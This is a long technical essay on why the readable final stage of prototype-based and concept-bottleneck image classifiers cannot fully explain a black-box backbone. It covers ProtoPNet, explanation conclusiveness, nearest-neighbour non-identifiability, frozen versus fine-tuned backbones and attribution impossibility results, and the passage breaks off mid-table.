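# The limits of explaining a classifier whose feature extractor is a black box

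## The parts of a classifier and what an explanation of it claims

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a species of bird, a make of car, or a benign or malignant mole. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the label from the pixels using millions of learned weights. Nobody can follow that computation by reading the weights, and people who have to act on a label, such as doctors, often want to know what it is based on. One popular compromise uses a deep network for most of the computation and adds a last stage that a person can follow. The network turns the picture into a set of numbers. The last stage compares those numbers with stored examples, or converts them into named attributes such as "curved beak", and adds up points for each class.

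Researchers commonly call such a classifier interpretable by design. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana et al., 2024) calls it at best "partially interpretable", because a person can read only the final step. Before deciding which label fits, it helps to know what the readable part consists of and what someone claims by offering it as an explanation.

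### Backbone, matching layer and head

Nearly all classifiers of this kind apply three functions in sequence. The *backbone* $f$ is the deep network, which turns an image $x$ into numbers called *features*, $z = f(x)$. A matching layer $g$ turns the features into a list of activations $a = g(z)$, one for each stored example. In designs that use named concepts instead, $g$ is a concept layer and the activations are concept scores. The *head* $h$ turns the activations into one score per class, usually by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the products. The label is the class with the highest score in $h(g(f(x)))$. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, use these letters for both families of model. A person can check $h$ with a pocket calculator, but almost all the learned weights are in $f$.

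Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives "black box" two meanings: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. The backbones of these classifiers are seldom secret. Anyone can download the weights of DINOv2, for example, an image network that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, add a very sparse head to it. They pass DINOv2's output through a small trained network, keep 50 of the resulting features, and assign five to each class with weights of one and all other weights set to zero. They still describe the underlying architecture as opaque and its features as entangled. An engineer who has the weights can run the network on any picture, or alter it, and still not know what a given feature responds to. For the purpose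 of explanation, a backbone is opaque until someone has verified a human-readable account of its features.

Zimmermann and colleagues keep the backbone *frozen*, meaning its weights do not change after the original training. Other designers *fine-tune* it, training its weights further together with the new last stage.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a label

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which most later work in this line builds on. The idea comes from the way a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by pointing to a head or wing bar and saying that it looks like that of a known species. Chen and colleagues trained the network on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has since become the standard test for classifiers of this sort. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski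 and colleagues (2025) counted 53 papers on such part-prototype networks in leading venues between 2019 and 2025.

The backbone takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It is an ordinary convolutional network, trained on general images and then fine-tuned, with two small layers added at the end. It outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds roughly to a square patch of the photograph 32 pixels wide.

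A *prototype* is a stored vector of the same length as the vector in a cell. There are ten for each species, so 2,000 in all. For every prototype $p$ the matching layer goes through the 49 cells and computes the squared distance $d = \lVert z_{\text{cell}} - p \rVert^2$ between the cell's vector and the prototype. It then converts distance into similarity:

$$s(d) = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

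where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. When $d$ is zero the similarity takes its largest value, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$; as $d$ grows the fraction approaches one and the similarity falls towards zero. The constant keeps a perfect match from scoring infinity. Most of the curve's drop happens very close to the prototype. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the ceiling is about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.0014 scores 6.5, and a squared distance of 0.0124 scores 4.4.

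Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per cell, and the layer keeps only the largest. This number, the prototype's activation, measures how closely the best-matching cell resembles the prototype, wherever that cell lies in the picture. For each species, the head multiplies the 2,000 activations by their weights and adds the results. In training, a prototype starts with weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. A last round of training adjusts only the head and pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a species' score hardly depends on matches to other species' prototypes.

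So far a prototype is only a vector, which nobody can look at. Chen and colleagues therefore add a step called projection. Partway through training, they replace each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then exactly the vector the backbone produces at one cell of a real photograph, so that photograph can represent it. Chen and colleagues also prove that projection leaves a correct label unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead. The required lead is large, almost 14 points at minimum with ten prototypes per class and weights of one for a class's own prototypes and zero for the rest.

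To show where a match lies, they smoothly enlarge the prototype's 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a heatmap. For the prototype's own picture, they also draw the smallest rectangle around all pixels at or above the map's 95th percentile. Later papers sometimes use the 90th. Because the cutoff is a percentile, there is always a rectangle to draw, and the top 5% of a 224 by 224 map is about 2,500 pixels whether the match is strong or weak.

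Chen and colleagues walk through one test image of a red-bellied woodpecker. The first prototype of that species activates most on the bird's head, with a similarity of 6.499, and the second on its wing, with 4.392. The classification head weights these and the other similarities and adds them up for each species. Red-bellied woodpecker gets the highest sum, so the image is labeled correctly. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network with an ordinary last layer, and with two of the six it was higher.

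### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts where ProtoPNet uses prototypes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to predict its concept from labelled images. For the birds, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer from attributes to species. When they trained the two stages jointly, the species error was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an unconstrained network, and the attribute error was only about 3%. The design is attractive because a user can correct the concept scores. If the model has scored the wing as black and she can see that it is brown, she overwrites the score and the linear layer returns new species scores. Her correction makes sense only if the score for "black wing" tracks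 black wings, and Koh and colleagues propose to check this by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images. They add in a footnote that a model can pass this check by using spurious correlations.

### Four claims about one woodpecker

A user who asks ProtoPNet about the woodpecker sees the photograph with a box around the head, a training photograph with a box around another head, the similarity 6.499, a weight and their product. Under that come the wing with its 4.392, further rows of the same kind, and a total. Anyone who offers this display as the explanation of the label asserts at least four things:

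- *The score claim*: the listed activations and weights, combined as shown, produced the class score.
- *The sufficiency claim*: the items shown are enough to fix the decision. Given this head match and this wing match, the label had to be red-bellied woodpecker.
- *The location claim*: the evidence for the head match lies inside the box on the head.
- *The meaning claim*: the prototype stands for what a person takes it to stand for, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and not for some reddish texture that also turns up on bark.

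The score claim is the only one that a person can verify from the classifier's head, by multiplying each similarity by its weight, adding the results, and comparing the total with the model's output. Rudin has this in mind when she writes that the prototypes and their weighted similarities are the model's actual computations, unlike the output of a second model fitted afterwards to imitate the first. The weights matter as much as the similarities. In PIP-Net, a later prototype network, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues found average weights of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. A modest similarity with a large weight can add more to the score than a close match with a small weight, so ranking prototypes by similarity alone can mislead readers about which counted most.

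A toy example shows that a prototype explanation can be insufficient to determine the predicted class. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, imagine a network with two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The emperor weights are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0; the royal weights are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15. One photograph gives activations of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, so royal wins by 115 points to 47. The strongest activation is the 8 for "royal beak", and a display limited to the top match would give that beak as the reason. A second photograph gives activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The top match is the same beak with the same 8, but emperor wins by 137 to 115. The first display was accurate, but it left out the activations that could have changed the result, so a reader couldn't tell that they were low enough for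 royal to win. ProtoPNet usually displays more than one prototype, but the display can still be insufficient because, as *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out, the number of prototypes to report is fixed before the network has seen the image. Whether that number is enough for a particular image has to be calculated separately.

The location claim is about pixels, but the head receives only the feature grid. Each of the backbone's many convolutional layers mixes neighbouring positions, so the vector in the cell over the woodpecker's head may contain information from the trunk, the sky or the tail. The heatmap shows only which cell matched. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests the location claim by altering only the pixels outside the highlighted region and finding the largest change this can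 cause in the prototype's similarity map. If that change is zero, the claim holds. Finding it requires running the backbone many times.

Chen and colleagues infer the meaning claim from closeness in feature space. A large activation means that some cell lies very close to the prototype in that space, and "this in turn means", they write, that some patch of the image has a similar concept to the one the prototype represents. The first step follows from the similarity formula. The second is a hypothesis about $f$, namely that the backbone puts things close together only when they are alike in a way people would recognise. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) denies that the first step entails the second. Elhadri and colleagues note that even when a match looks apt, the display does not specify whether shape, colour or texture produced it. Two birdwatchers could therefore look at the same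 pair of heads and disagree about what the network had matched.

Naming a unit, as a concept bottleneck does, doesn't establish what the unit detects. Koh and colleagues reduced noise in their attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, observe that a network could then score 100% on the attributes by recognising the species and outputting that species' labels, without using the beak or the wing at all. They also found that the voted labels matched what annotators had recorded for each photograph on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Some of the disagreement is surely careless annotation. Still, a model that is right on 97% of the voted labels is more accurate than a faithful report of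 the visible attributes would be expected to be, and cues to the species are the obvious source of the difference. High concept accuracy on these labels is therefore weak evidence that a unit named "curved beak" detects curved beaks.

### When an explanation is conclusive

The two penguin photographs suggest a general test. They shared an explanation and differed in the label, so the explanation could not have settled the label. The same reasoning works with two models in place of two images. Write $E(M,x)$ for the explanation of model $M$ on input $x$, and $B(M,x)$ for the behaviour that someone wants explained. An explanation is *conclusive* about that behaviour, within a class of models and inputs, if

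$$E(M,x) = E(M',x') \;\Rightarrow\; B(M,x) = B(M',x')$$

for every two pairs $(M,x)$ and $(M',x')$ in the class. In words, whoever knows the explanation can work out the behaviour, because no rival in the class fits the same explanation and behaves otherwise. A single counterexample is enough to refute conclusiveness. Agreement in the cases that somebody happened to try does not establish it.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give a graded version of the sufficiency claim for a single model. Their *consistency* is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction, when inputs come at the rates expected in use. On average, it equals the success rate of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses each label as often as it occurs with that explanation. A second measure covers explanations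 that are true of more inputs than the system gives them for. If "contains a zebra" is ever the reason for labelling a landscape savannah, then every landscape with a zebra should get that label, even one where the system cites a baobab tree instead. An explanation with a consistency of 0.95 is not conclusive, but it may be good evidence for many purposes.

Whether an explanation passes the test depends on the question. The complete list of the woodpecker's 2,000 activations, together with the head's weights, settles which label the classifier gives, since the label follows by arithmetic. It does not settle whether the label would stay the same if the red on the bird's head were grey. A second backbone could agree with the first on every photograph in the display but differ on a version with the head repainted grey. The display would show the same boxes, similarities, weights and total for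 both models, yet they could label the grey-headed bird differently. Some explanations fail on much simpler questions. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. They look essentially the same, so such a map cannot explain why the classifier answered husky rather than flute.

The class of rivals matters just as much. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials if people will use the system in North America, but not if they will use it in Australia. Only the inputs that could count against the explanation differ between the two places. The choice of rival models matters in a similar way. If any backbone is allowed, an opponent can always construct one like the second backbone above, so doing so shows little. *Impossibility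 Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) assumes much less. It considers common methods that score how much each input feature contributed. Its main theorem shows that if the class of models is even "mildly rich", nobody can conclude, without strong further assumptions, that a user of the scores beats random guessing about how the model would behave on changed inputs.

At the other extreme, the class may contain only the network on the engineer's own disk. She can then repaint the woodpecker and run the network on the new picture. This experiment, not the display, gives her a definite answer for that picture. In practice, people rely on restrictions between these extremes. They assume that the backbone is smooth, that each cell depends only on its own patch, or that future photographs will resemble past ones. Each assumption shrinks the class of rivals and may turn an inconclusive explanation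 into a conclusive one. But each is also a claim about $f$ or about the world, and reading the head supplies no evidence for it.

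## What a readable last stage can show when the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned

Designers of prototype networks know that the head is only the last step of a long computation. They defend it by comparing it with the usual alternative, which is to train an ordinary network and explain its labels afterwards.

Rudin objects that an explanation of that kind is normally a second model built to imitate the first. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the explanation is wrong on the other 10%, and a user cannot tell whether it is right for her case. Even a near-perfect imitation can use different features from the original. For example, Rudin describes a system that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions by using race, and its readers would wrongly conclude that the original system does the same. A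 prototype network does not need a second model, and Chen and colleagues stress that their explanations are "actually used during classification".

*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, which criticizes prototype methods, grants that they give interpretable decisions in many cases. Critics dispute what the network compares. Elhadri and colleagues list the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by looking at the architecture. The third is a claim about the backbone, and critics reject it as unproven.

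Rudin's side is right about the score claim, since anyone can redo the sum. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) notes an exception in ProtoPNet, whose heatmap colours every cell although only the best-matching cell counts towards the score. A reader may therefore see warm regions that added nothing to the score. Rudin's side is also right about sufficiency, provided the explanation lists all the activations and weights, not just the top few matches.

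The critics are right that correct addition in the classification head doesn't support the claims about location and meaning, but those claims could still be true. A particular ProtoPNet may well match one bird's head with another's, and only experiments on that network can show whether it does.

### The same scores with different nearest neighbours

A small piece of linear algebra shows how far a readable head can be from fixing what counts as similar. Suppose a classifier has a linear head, so that its class scores are $Wz$ with $z = f(x)$. Suppose also that someone explains each label by showing the stored training example whose features lie nearest to those of the new image. Now take any invertible matrix $A$ and build a second classifier with backbone $Af$ and head $WA^{-1}$. Its scores are

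$$(WA^{-1})(A f(x)) = W f(x),$$

the same as before for every image. The squared distance between an image and a stored example $z_i$, however, has become

$$\lVert Az - Az_i \rVert^2 = (z - z_i)^\top A^\top A\,(z - z_i).$$

Applying a linear map $A$ to the features preserves every ranking by distance only if $A^\top A$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning $A$ rotates or reflects the feature space and scales it evenly. Any other $A$ stretches some directions more than others, which can change the order of a point's nearest neighbours.

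An example with two features shows this. The new image is at (0, 0), and two stored examples, P and Q, are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The head is (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the two features. If $A = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ multiplies the first feature by four, the head (1/4, 1) keeps every score the same.

| | Features, first classifier | Distance | Score | Features, second classifier | Distance | Score |
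|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | (0, 0) | | 0 | (0, 0) | | 0 |
| Example P | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Example Q | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The first classifier's nearest example is P and the second's is Q. The two classifiers give every image the same scores, so no test on images could tell them apart, yet they would show a user different precedents for the same label. The nearest example is therefore not identifiable from the scores.

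An engineer who has the weights can look up the nearest stored example in her own network, but she can't treat it as the reason for the score, because the head never used the distance. The explanation also fails the test for conclusiveness within a single model. If the first classifier answers "yes" when the score exceeds 0.5, the new image and example P get different labels, because the new image scores 0 and P scores 1, even though P is the nearest stored example to both.

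Several papers make versions of this argument, mostly about *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) shows that equally good solutions of the same training problem can give word vectors different cosine similarities. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the product of two learned vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by some number, and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by it, changes no prediction. One common training penalty is also unchanged, so training does not favour any of these solutions over the others. In one of them, for a model of full rank, the cosine similarity between any two different items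 is exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. A second common penalty, which acts on the two sets of vectors separately, removes this freedom to rescale. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities are the best ones semantically.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the derivation for any hidden layer followed by a linear one and measures the effect on images. He trained a small convolutional network to 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Before the last layer, he then inserted matrices that stretched the features more and more unevenly, and he adjusted that layer to cancel each one. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, about 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but every predicted label stayed the same.

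Cain chose those matrices by hand, but training is more likely to produce some equivalent networks than others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) observes that gradient descent is sensitive to linear transformations, so the scale of a direction in feature space may reflect something the network has learned. A similarity measure that ignored scale would discard this information. Neighbours in a trained network's feature space may therefore be informative, and the algebra shows only that the class scores can't confirm whether they are.

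### When distance is part of the computation

One way to remove the freedom is to agree on a standard set of coordinates. Cain suggests *whitening*, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. Distances measured after whitening are the same for $f$ and for $Af$, so the nearest example becomes unique for a given set of images. Whitening is still a choice, however, and it can change the features drastically. In a network Cain trained on handwritten digits, the variance-like quantities that whitening equalises ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so directions in which the features hardly varied came to count as much as the direction in which they varied most.

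*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem is measuring distances in a geometry the network was never trained for. If training forces every vector to have length one, uneven rescaling would push vectors off the unit sphere, at least when they point in enough different directions, so the equivalent rescaled solutions are no longer available. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the optimiser has already settled on an arbitrary scaling.

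ProtoPNet meets Bouhsine's condition because its head receives similarities computed from distances and its training loss includes the same distances, so the matrix argument does not apply to it directly. If P and Q from the table are prototypes, their squared distances from the new image before the stretch are 1 and 4, which ProtoPNet's formula turns into activations of about 0.69 and 0.22. After the stretch, the squared distances are 16 and 4, and the activations are about 0.06 and 0.22. In general, no adjustment of the linear head can undo this change for all images at once. The stretched network is therefore a different classifier, and tests on images can reveal the difference.

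In ProtoPNet, then, "nearest" has a definite meaning that affects the label, but training on species labels fixed that meaning. Two terms in its training objective reward the backbone for placing at least one patch of each photograph near a prototype of its own species and all patches far from the prototypes of other species. Chen and colleagues expect this to produce clusters that make semantic sense, but the reward is the same whether the patches in a cluster share a beak shape, a feather texture or a habitat that the species favours.

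### Rebuilding a trained head exactly

Rudin writes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and that the original would then have been interpretable. The network built by Tan and colleagues is faithful without being fully interpretable, because it reproduces a trained classifier's scores with no approximation error but leaves the backbone as unreadable as it was.

They begin with an ordinary network whose score for a class is the dot product of a class vector $v$ with the features, averaged over all cells. They split the vector into a few parts,

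$$v = \tilde p_1 + \tilde p_2 + \dots + \tilde p_k,$$

so that the score becomes a sum of $k$ contributions, each with its own heatmap. To find the parts, they first take the features of the class's training images and approximate them as sums of $k$ non-negative patterns. In photographs of birds, with $k = 3$, these patterns tend to light up on the head, the wing and the belly. Next they scale the patterns so that their sum comes as close as possible to $v$. A handful of patterns cannot reproduce a vector of 512 numbers, so something is left over. They divide this remainder among the parts, choosing the shares so that each share's heatmap resembles the heatmap of the pattern it joins.

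The design guarantees that the result keeps the original accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this is 75.1% with a ResNet-34 backbone. Tan and colleagues got 65.5% when they trained a ProtoPNet on the same backbone. The score claim holds exactly. It applies to all cells because this design averages over them instead of keeping the largest.

But infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $v$. If $v$ is (3, 1), it can be the sum of (2, 0) and (1, 1), or of (0, 1) and (3, 0). For an image with features (1, 1), both splits give a score of 4, but the first credits 2 points to each part and the second credits 1 and 3. Tan and colleagues choose a split by how its heatmaps look, which is sensible, but the classifier's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that split over another.

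The ablation shows how much accuracy depends on the remainder. On ResNet-34 with three patterns per class, the scaled patterns alone reached 16.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and adding the remainder brought it back to 75.1%. Ten patterns per class reached 28.4% without the remainder. A vision transformer did better, with 50.8% from three patterns alone and 76.3% with the remainder. In the ResNet, then, much of the information that separates classes is in the part of the vector that the readable patterns failed to capture. The constraint on heatmaps keeps that part from changing where a prototype lights up, but does not make it readable.

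Tan and colleagues also checked the prototypes against annotated body parts. On CUB-200-2011 with ResNet-34, 62.3% of them landed on the same part across different photographs, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier prototype network. They acknowledge that the decomposition can find little if the trained network has no distinct features for an object.

### What freezing keeps

Tan and colleagues trained their whole bird network on the species labels before analyzing its head. Other designers freeze a general-purpose backbone, so that $f$ stays the same function when they train a new head for another task. If someone verifies that a feature of DINOv2 responds to stripes, that finding carries over to every classifier built on the frozen network, as long as the new pictures resemble the ones tested.

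For the same reason, a frozen backbone keeps whatever features it learned in pretraining. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports tests in which people predicted where a feature would respond in a new image and described what it represented. The features of every large pretrained vision model in the study were harder for people to interpret than those of an older supervised network of similar size. Performance on other tasks did not predict the gap. A designer who picks the most accurate backbone available and freezes it may therefore be stuck with features that are harder to interpret.

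In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) show what a prototype head can do with a frozen backbone. They take a trained classifier and replace only its head. First they learn a *codebook*, a list of prototype vectors, with about ten times as many entries as there are classes. Each prototype moves towards the feature vectors for which it is the closest prototype by cosine similarity. This step doesn't use class labels. Then they train the new head. Each cell divides one unit of activation among the prototypes, with most of it going to the closest. The head takes each prototype's highest activation anywhere in the image and multiplies it by a non-negative weight for each class.

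On the bird photographs, this gave 87.6% accuracy with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, against 88.4% for the unconstrained network. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it gave 77.9% against 80.9%. So freezing the backbone need not reduce accuracy much. The prototypes were less consistent. *Purity* measures the share of a prototype's patches that overlap the same annotated part of the bird, and ProtoQuant's average on test images was 0.47. On average, then, a prototype's most common part appears in fewer than half of its patches, so a viewer who takes a prototype to mean "wing" would find no wing in many of them.

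The explanations also have to be long. The frozen model scored 87.8% with all its prototypes, but accuracy fell to 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues allowed each class only its ten most heavily weighted prototypes. They conclude that frozen features spread the information that separates species over many prototypes. This matters for the sufficiency claim because a display of ten prototypes per class would omit evidence that many correct labels depend on. A version that they pruned and then tuned further scored 86.1% with ten prototypes per class. They describe this tuning in a caption as a change to the codebook, so the result does not appear to show a benefit from fine-tuning the backbone.

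Even when the backbone is frozen, the head's prototypes may explain nothing. In *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, Tao, Won and Choi (2026) examined a system that scans objects in three dimensions and then recognises them in photographs. A small trained network converts frozen DINOv2 features into 45 numbers, which the head compares with one stored prototype per object. Each prototype also has 45 numbers, which describe the object's scanned shape. They retrained the small network with descriptions of random shapes in place of the real prototypes, and again with each real prototype assigned to the wrong object.

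On 28 industrial parts, the head scored 56.6% with the real shapes, 56.0% with random ones and 55.7% with the wrong ones. On 28 household objects, it scored 2.8 points higher with the real shapes than with the wrong ones, but this advantage disappeared once the system combined the head with direct image matching, and it did not appear with a second backbone. The head, a small trained network, had learned to match whichever targets it was given. When the system instead compared frozen features directly with averaged images of each object, with no trained network in between, assigning those averages to the wrong objects cut accuracy on the industrial parts from 56.0% to 1.3%.

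The arithmetic behind a display reading "this photograph matches the stored shape of part 12" would have been correct in all three versions, including the one where the stored shape belonged to a different part. These prototypes describe geometry, whereas ProtoPNet ties its prototypes more closely to the data by projecting them onto real image patches. But trained layers between a frozen backbone and a readable head are common, and Zimmermann and colleagues use them in their sparse model on DINOv2. In such designs, an audit of the backbone alone leaves out a part of $f$ that was trained for the task.

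### What fine-tuning changes

A designer who fine-tunes the backbone can train it to produce features that suit the explanation. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), which describes ProtoPNet's forerunner, attributes the method's high performance to a feature space that adapts during training. Some evidence suggests that adaptation also improves the prototypes. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) applies prototypes to networks that generate text. Adding a prototype head to a finished model and fine-tuning it preserved the quality of the predictions, but the prototypes stayed only weakly tied to the data. Training the head and backbone together from the start produced more sharply separated prototypes and organised the backbone's later layers around them. The later backbone designs that aim for readable features also rely on being able to train the backbone to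 produce them.

Fine-tuning the backbone produces a new model, and the explanation describes that model rather than the original. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a mole learns little from a ProtoPNet fine-tuned from the same backbone, since the two may agree on the label for different reasons. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) change the network deliberately. For classes that the network often confuses, they fit a small concept model to its scores, delete the concepts that contribute to errors, and then train the original network to imitate the edited concept model. Accuracy rose by up to 2.64 percentage points. Neither concept model fully describes the retrained network, because the first was fitted to the network before retraining and the second is a target that the retrained network only approximates.

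A second problem with fine-tuning is that the backbone can do the work that the head appears to do. Experiments on ordinary classifiers show that this is possible. In *Fix your classifier* (2018), a 56-layer network with an untrained last layer reached the same validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 as one with a trained last layer. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) reports similar results on ImageNet. Fixing the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.85 percentage points with all 1,000 classes, and removing it altogether lowered accuracy by 0.71 points with 512 classes. The backbone had learned to produce features that needed no further processing.

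ProtoPNet deliberately uses the same mechanism, keeping the head's weights at their starting values while the backbone trains. Chen and colleagues say that this forces the network to learn a meaningful feature space. It does force the backbone to arrange its features so that a very simple head can succeed, but that arrangement may not be meaningful to people. In an extreme case, the backbone could identify the species by some hidden process and write a code for it into one cell of the grid. Every crow photograph would then contain the crow code, so projection would turn that code into a prototype and show a patch of a crow. The similarities, weights and total would all be correct, but the head would only be reading out a decision the backbone had already made, and the patch on display might have nothing to do with it. Concept bottleneck models have a similar weakness, since correct labels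 can come from wrong concepts.

Trained ProtoPNets may not be this bad, but the accuracy of a fine-tuned prototype network is no evidence that it differs from the degenerate network in the example, which would be accurate too.

### Comparing the two directly

Nearly all published comparisons between frozen and fine-tuned prototype models also change something else. The accuracies in the first row come from *ComFe* (2024), which presents a prototype head for frozen vision transformers. ProtoTree, in the same row, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The remaining figures come from Janusz and colleagues.

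| Measure on CUB-200-2011 | Frozen backbone | Fine-tuned backbone | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ComFe 87.6% | ProtoPNet 79.2%, ProtoTree 82.2% | DINOv2 transformer against ResNet-34; the heads |
| Accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny | ProtoQuant 87.6% | PIP-Net 84.3% | The prototype method |
| Purity on test images | ProtoQuant 0.47 | ProtoPNet 0.46, PIP-Net 0.93 | The prototype method; PIP-Net's finer grid |
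| Training time per epoch | 11.5 s | 22.0 s | Little; both use ConvNeXt-Tiny |

ComFe's lead over ProtoPNet probably comes more from DINOv2 than from freezing. PIP-Net's purity of 0.93 is weaker support for fine-tuning than it looks, because its feature grid has 28 by 28 cells where the others have 7 by 7. When Janusz and colleagues gave PIP-Net the coarser grid, its purity dropped to 0.34. Their table lists this version under "frozen backbone", although the backbone's last stage was still trainable. The result therefore represents neither a fully frozen nor a fully fine-tuned backbone, and it doesn't separate the effect of the grid from that of the restricted training.

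*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of a pretrained model for images of the digestive tract, compares its rules only with classifiers that use the same frozen features. It argues that when the backbone and prototypes train together, nobody can separate the quality of the prototypes from the effect of adapting the backbone.

A fair test would keep the architecture, pretraining and prototype method fixed and change only whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) comes closest. Its method first groups the features of a frozen DINO network, DINOv2's predecessor, into prototypes for each class. These prototypes can already be used to recognise objects and are reasonably interpretable. Fine-tuning the feature space then improves accuracy greatly. Adding a training term that pulls each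 patch towards its own prototype improves accuracy further and restores the interpretability scores. These scores measure whether a prototype keeps landing on the same part of the object, whether it stays there when the image changes slightly, and whether it differs from the other prototypes. A fine-tuned prototype can score well on all three measures and still respond to the colour of a wing when the viewer thinks it responds to the shape.

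## Proofs that attribution and feature visualisation cannot settle how a network behaves

An engineer can apply two general tools to the backbone to find out what a prototype responds to, but for each tool there is a proof that two networks can give identical results and still behave very differently. *Feature attribution* scores each part of the input, such as a pixel, by how much it contributed to an output. *Feature visualisation* generates an image that makes a chosen unit of the network respond as strongly as possible. Both tools work on any output, whether a class score, a backbone feature or a prototype's activation.

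### Attribution as a hypothesis test

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if the input were different. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from attributions close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

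Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether an output rises or falls as one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. She sees only the attribution and must choose an answer, at random if she likes. Her *specificity* is the probability that she accepts "rises" when it is true, and her *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects "rises" when the output falls. Each is measured on the model where she does worst, among all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects "rises" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to one whatever rate she picks, so an attribution has guaranteed value only if it can raise the sum above one.

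The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Write $F$ for the output under study as a function of the input, and $\mu$ for the *baseline*, a set of reference inputs such as an all-black image or the training data. A method is *complete* if the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[F(X)].$$

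An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model $F$ is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Two of the most popular methods are complete and linear. *Integrated gradients* moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the slope for each feature on the way:

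$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

It is complete under mild smoothness conditions. *SHAP* starts from a baseline input and swaps in the features of the actual input one at a time. A feature's attribution is the average change in the output when that feature is swapped in, taken over all possible orders and over baseline inputs.

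### Four models of one feature

An example with a single feature $t$ shows what can go wrong. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | $F(t)$ up to $t = 0.5$ | $F(t)$ after $t = 0.5$ | Attribution at $t = 1$ | Slope at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | $t$ | $t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Peaked | $4t$ | $3 - 2t$ | 1 | −2 |
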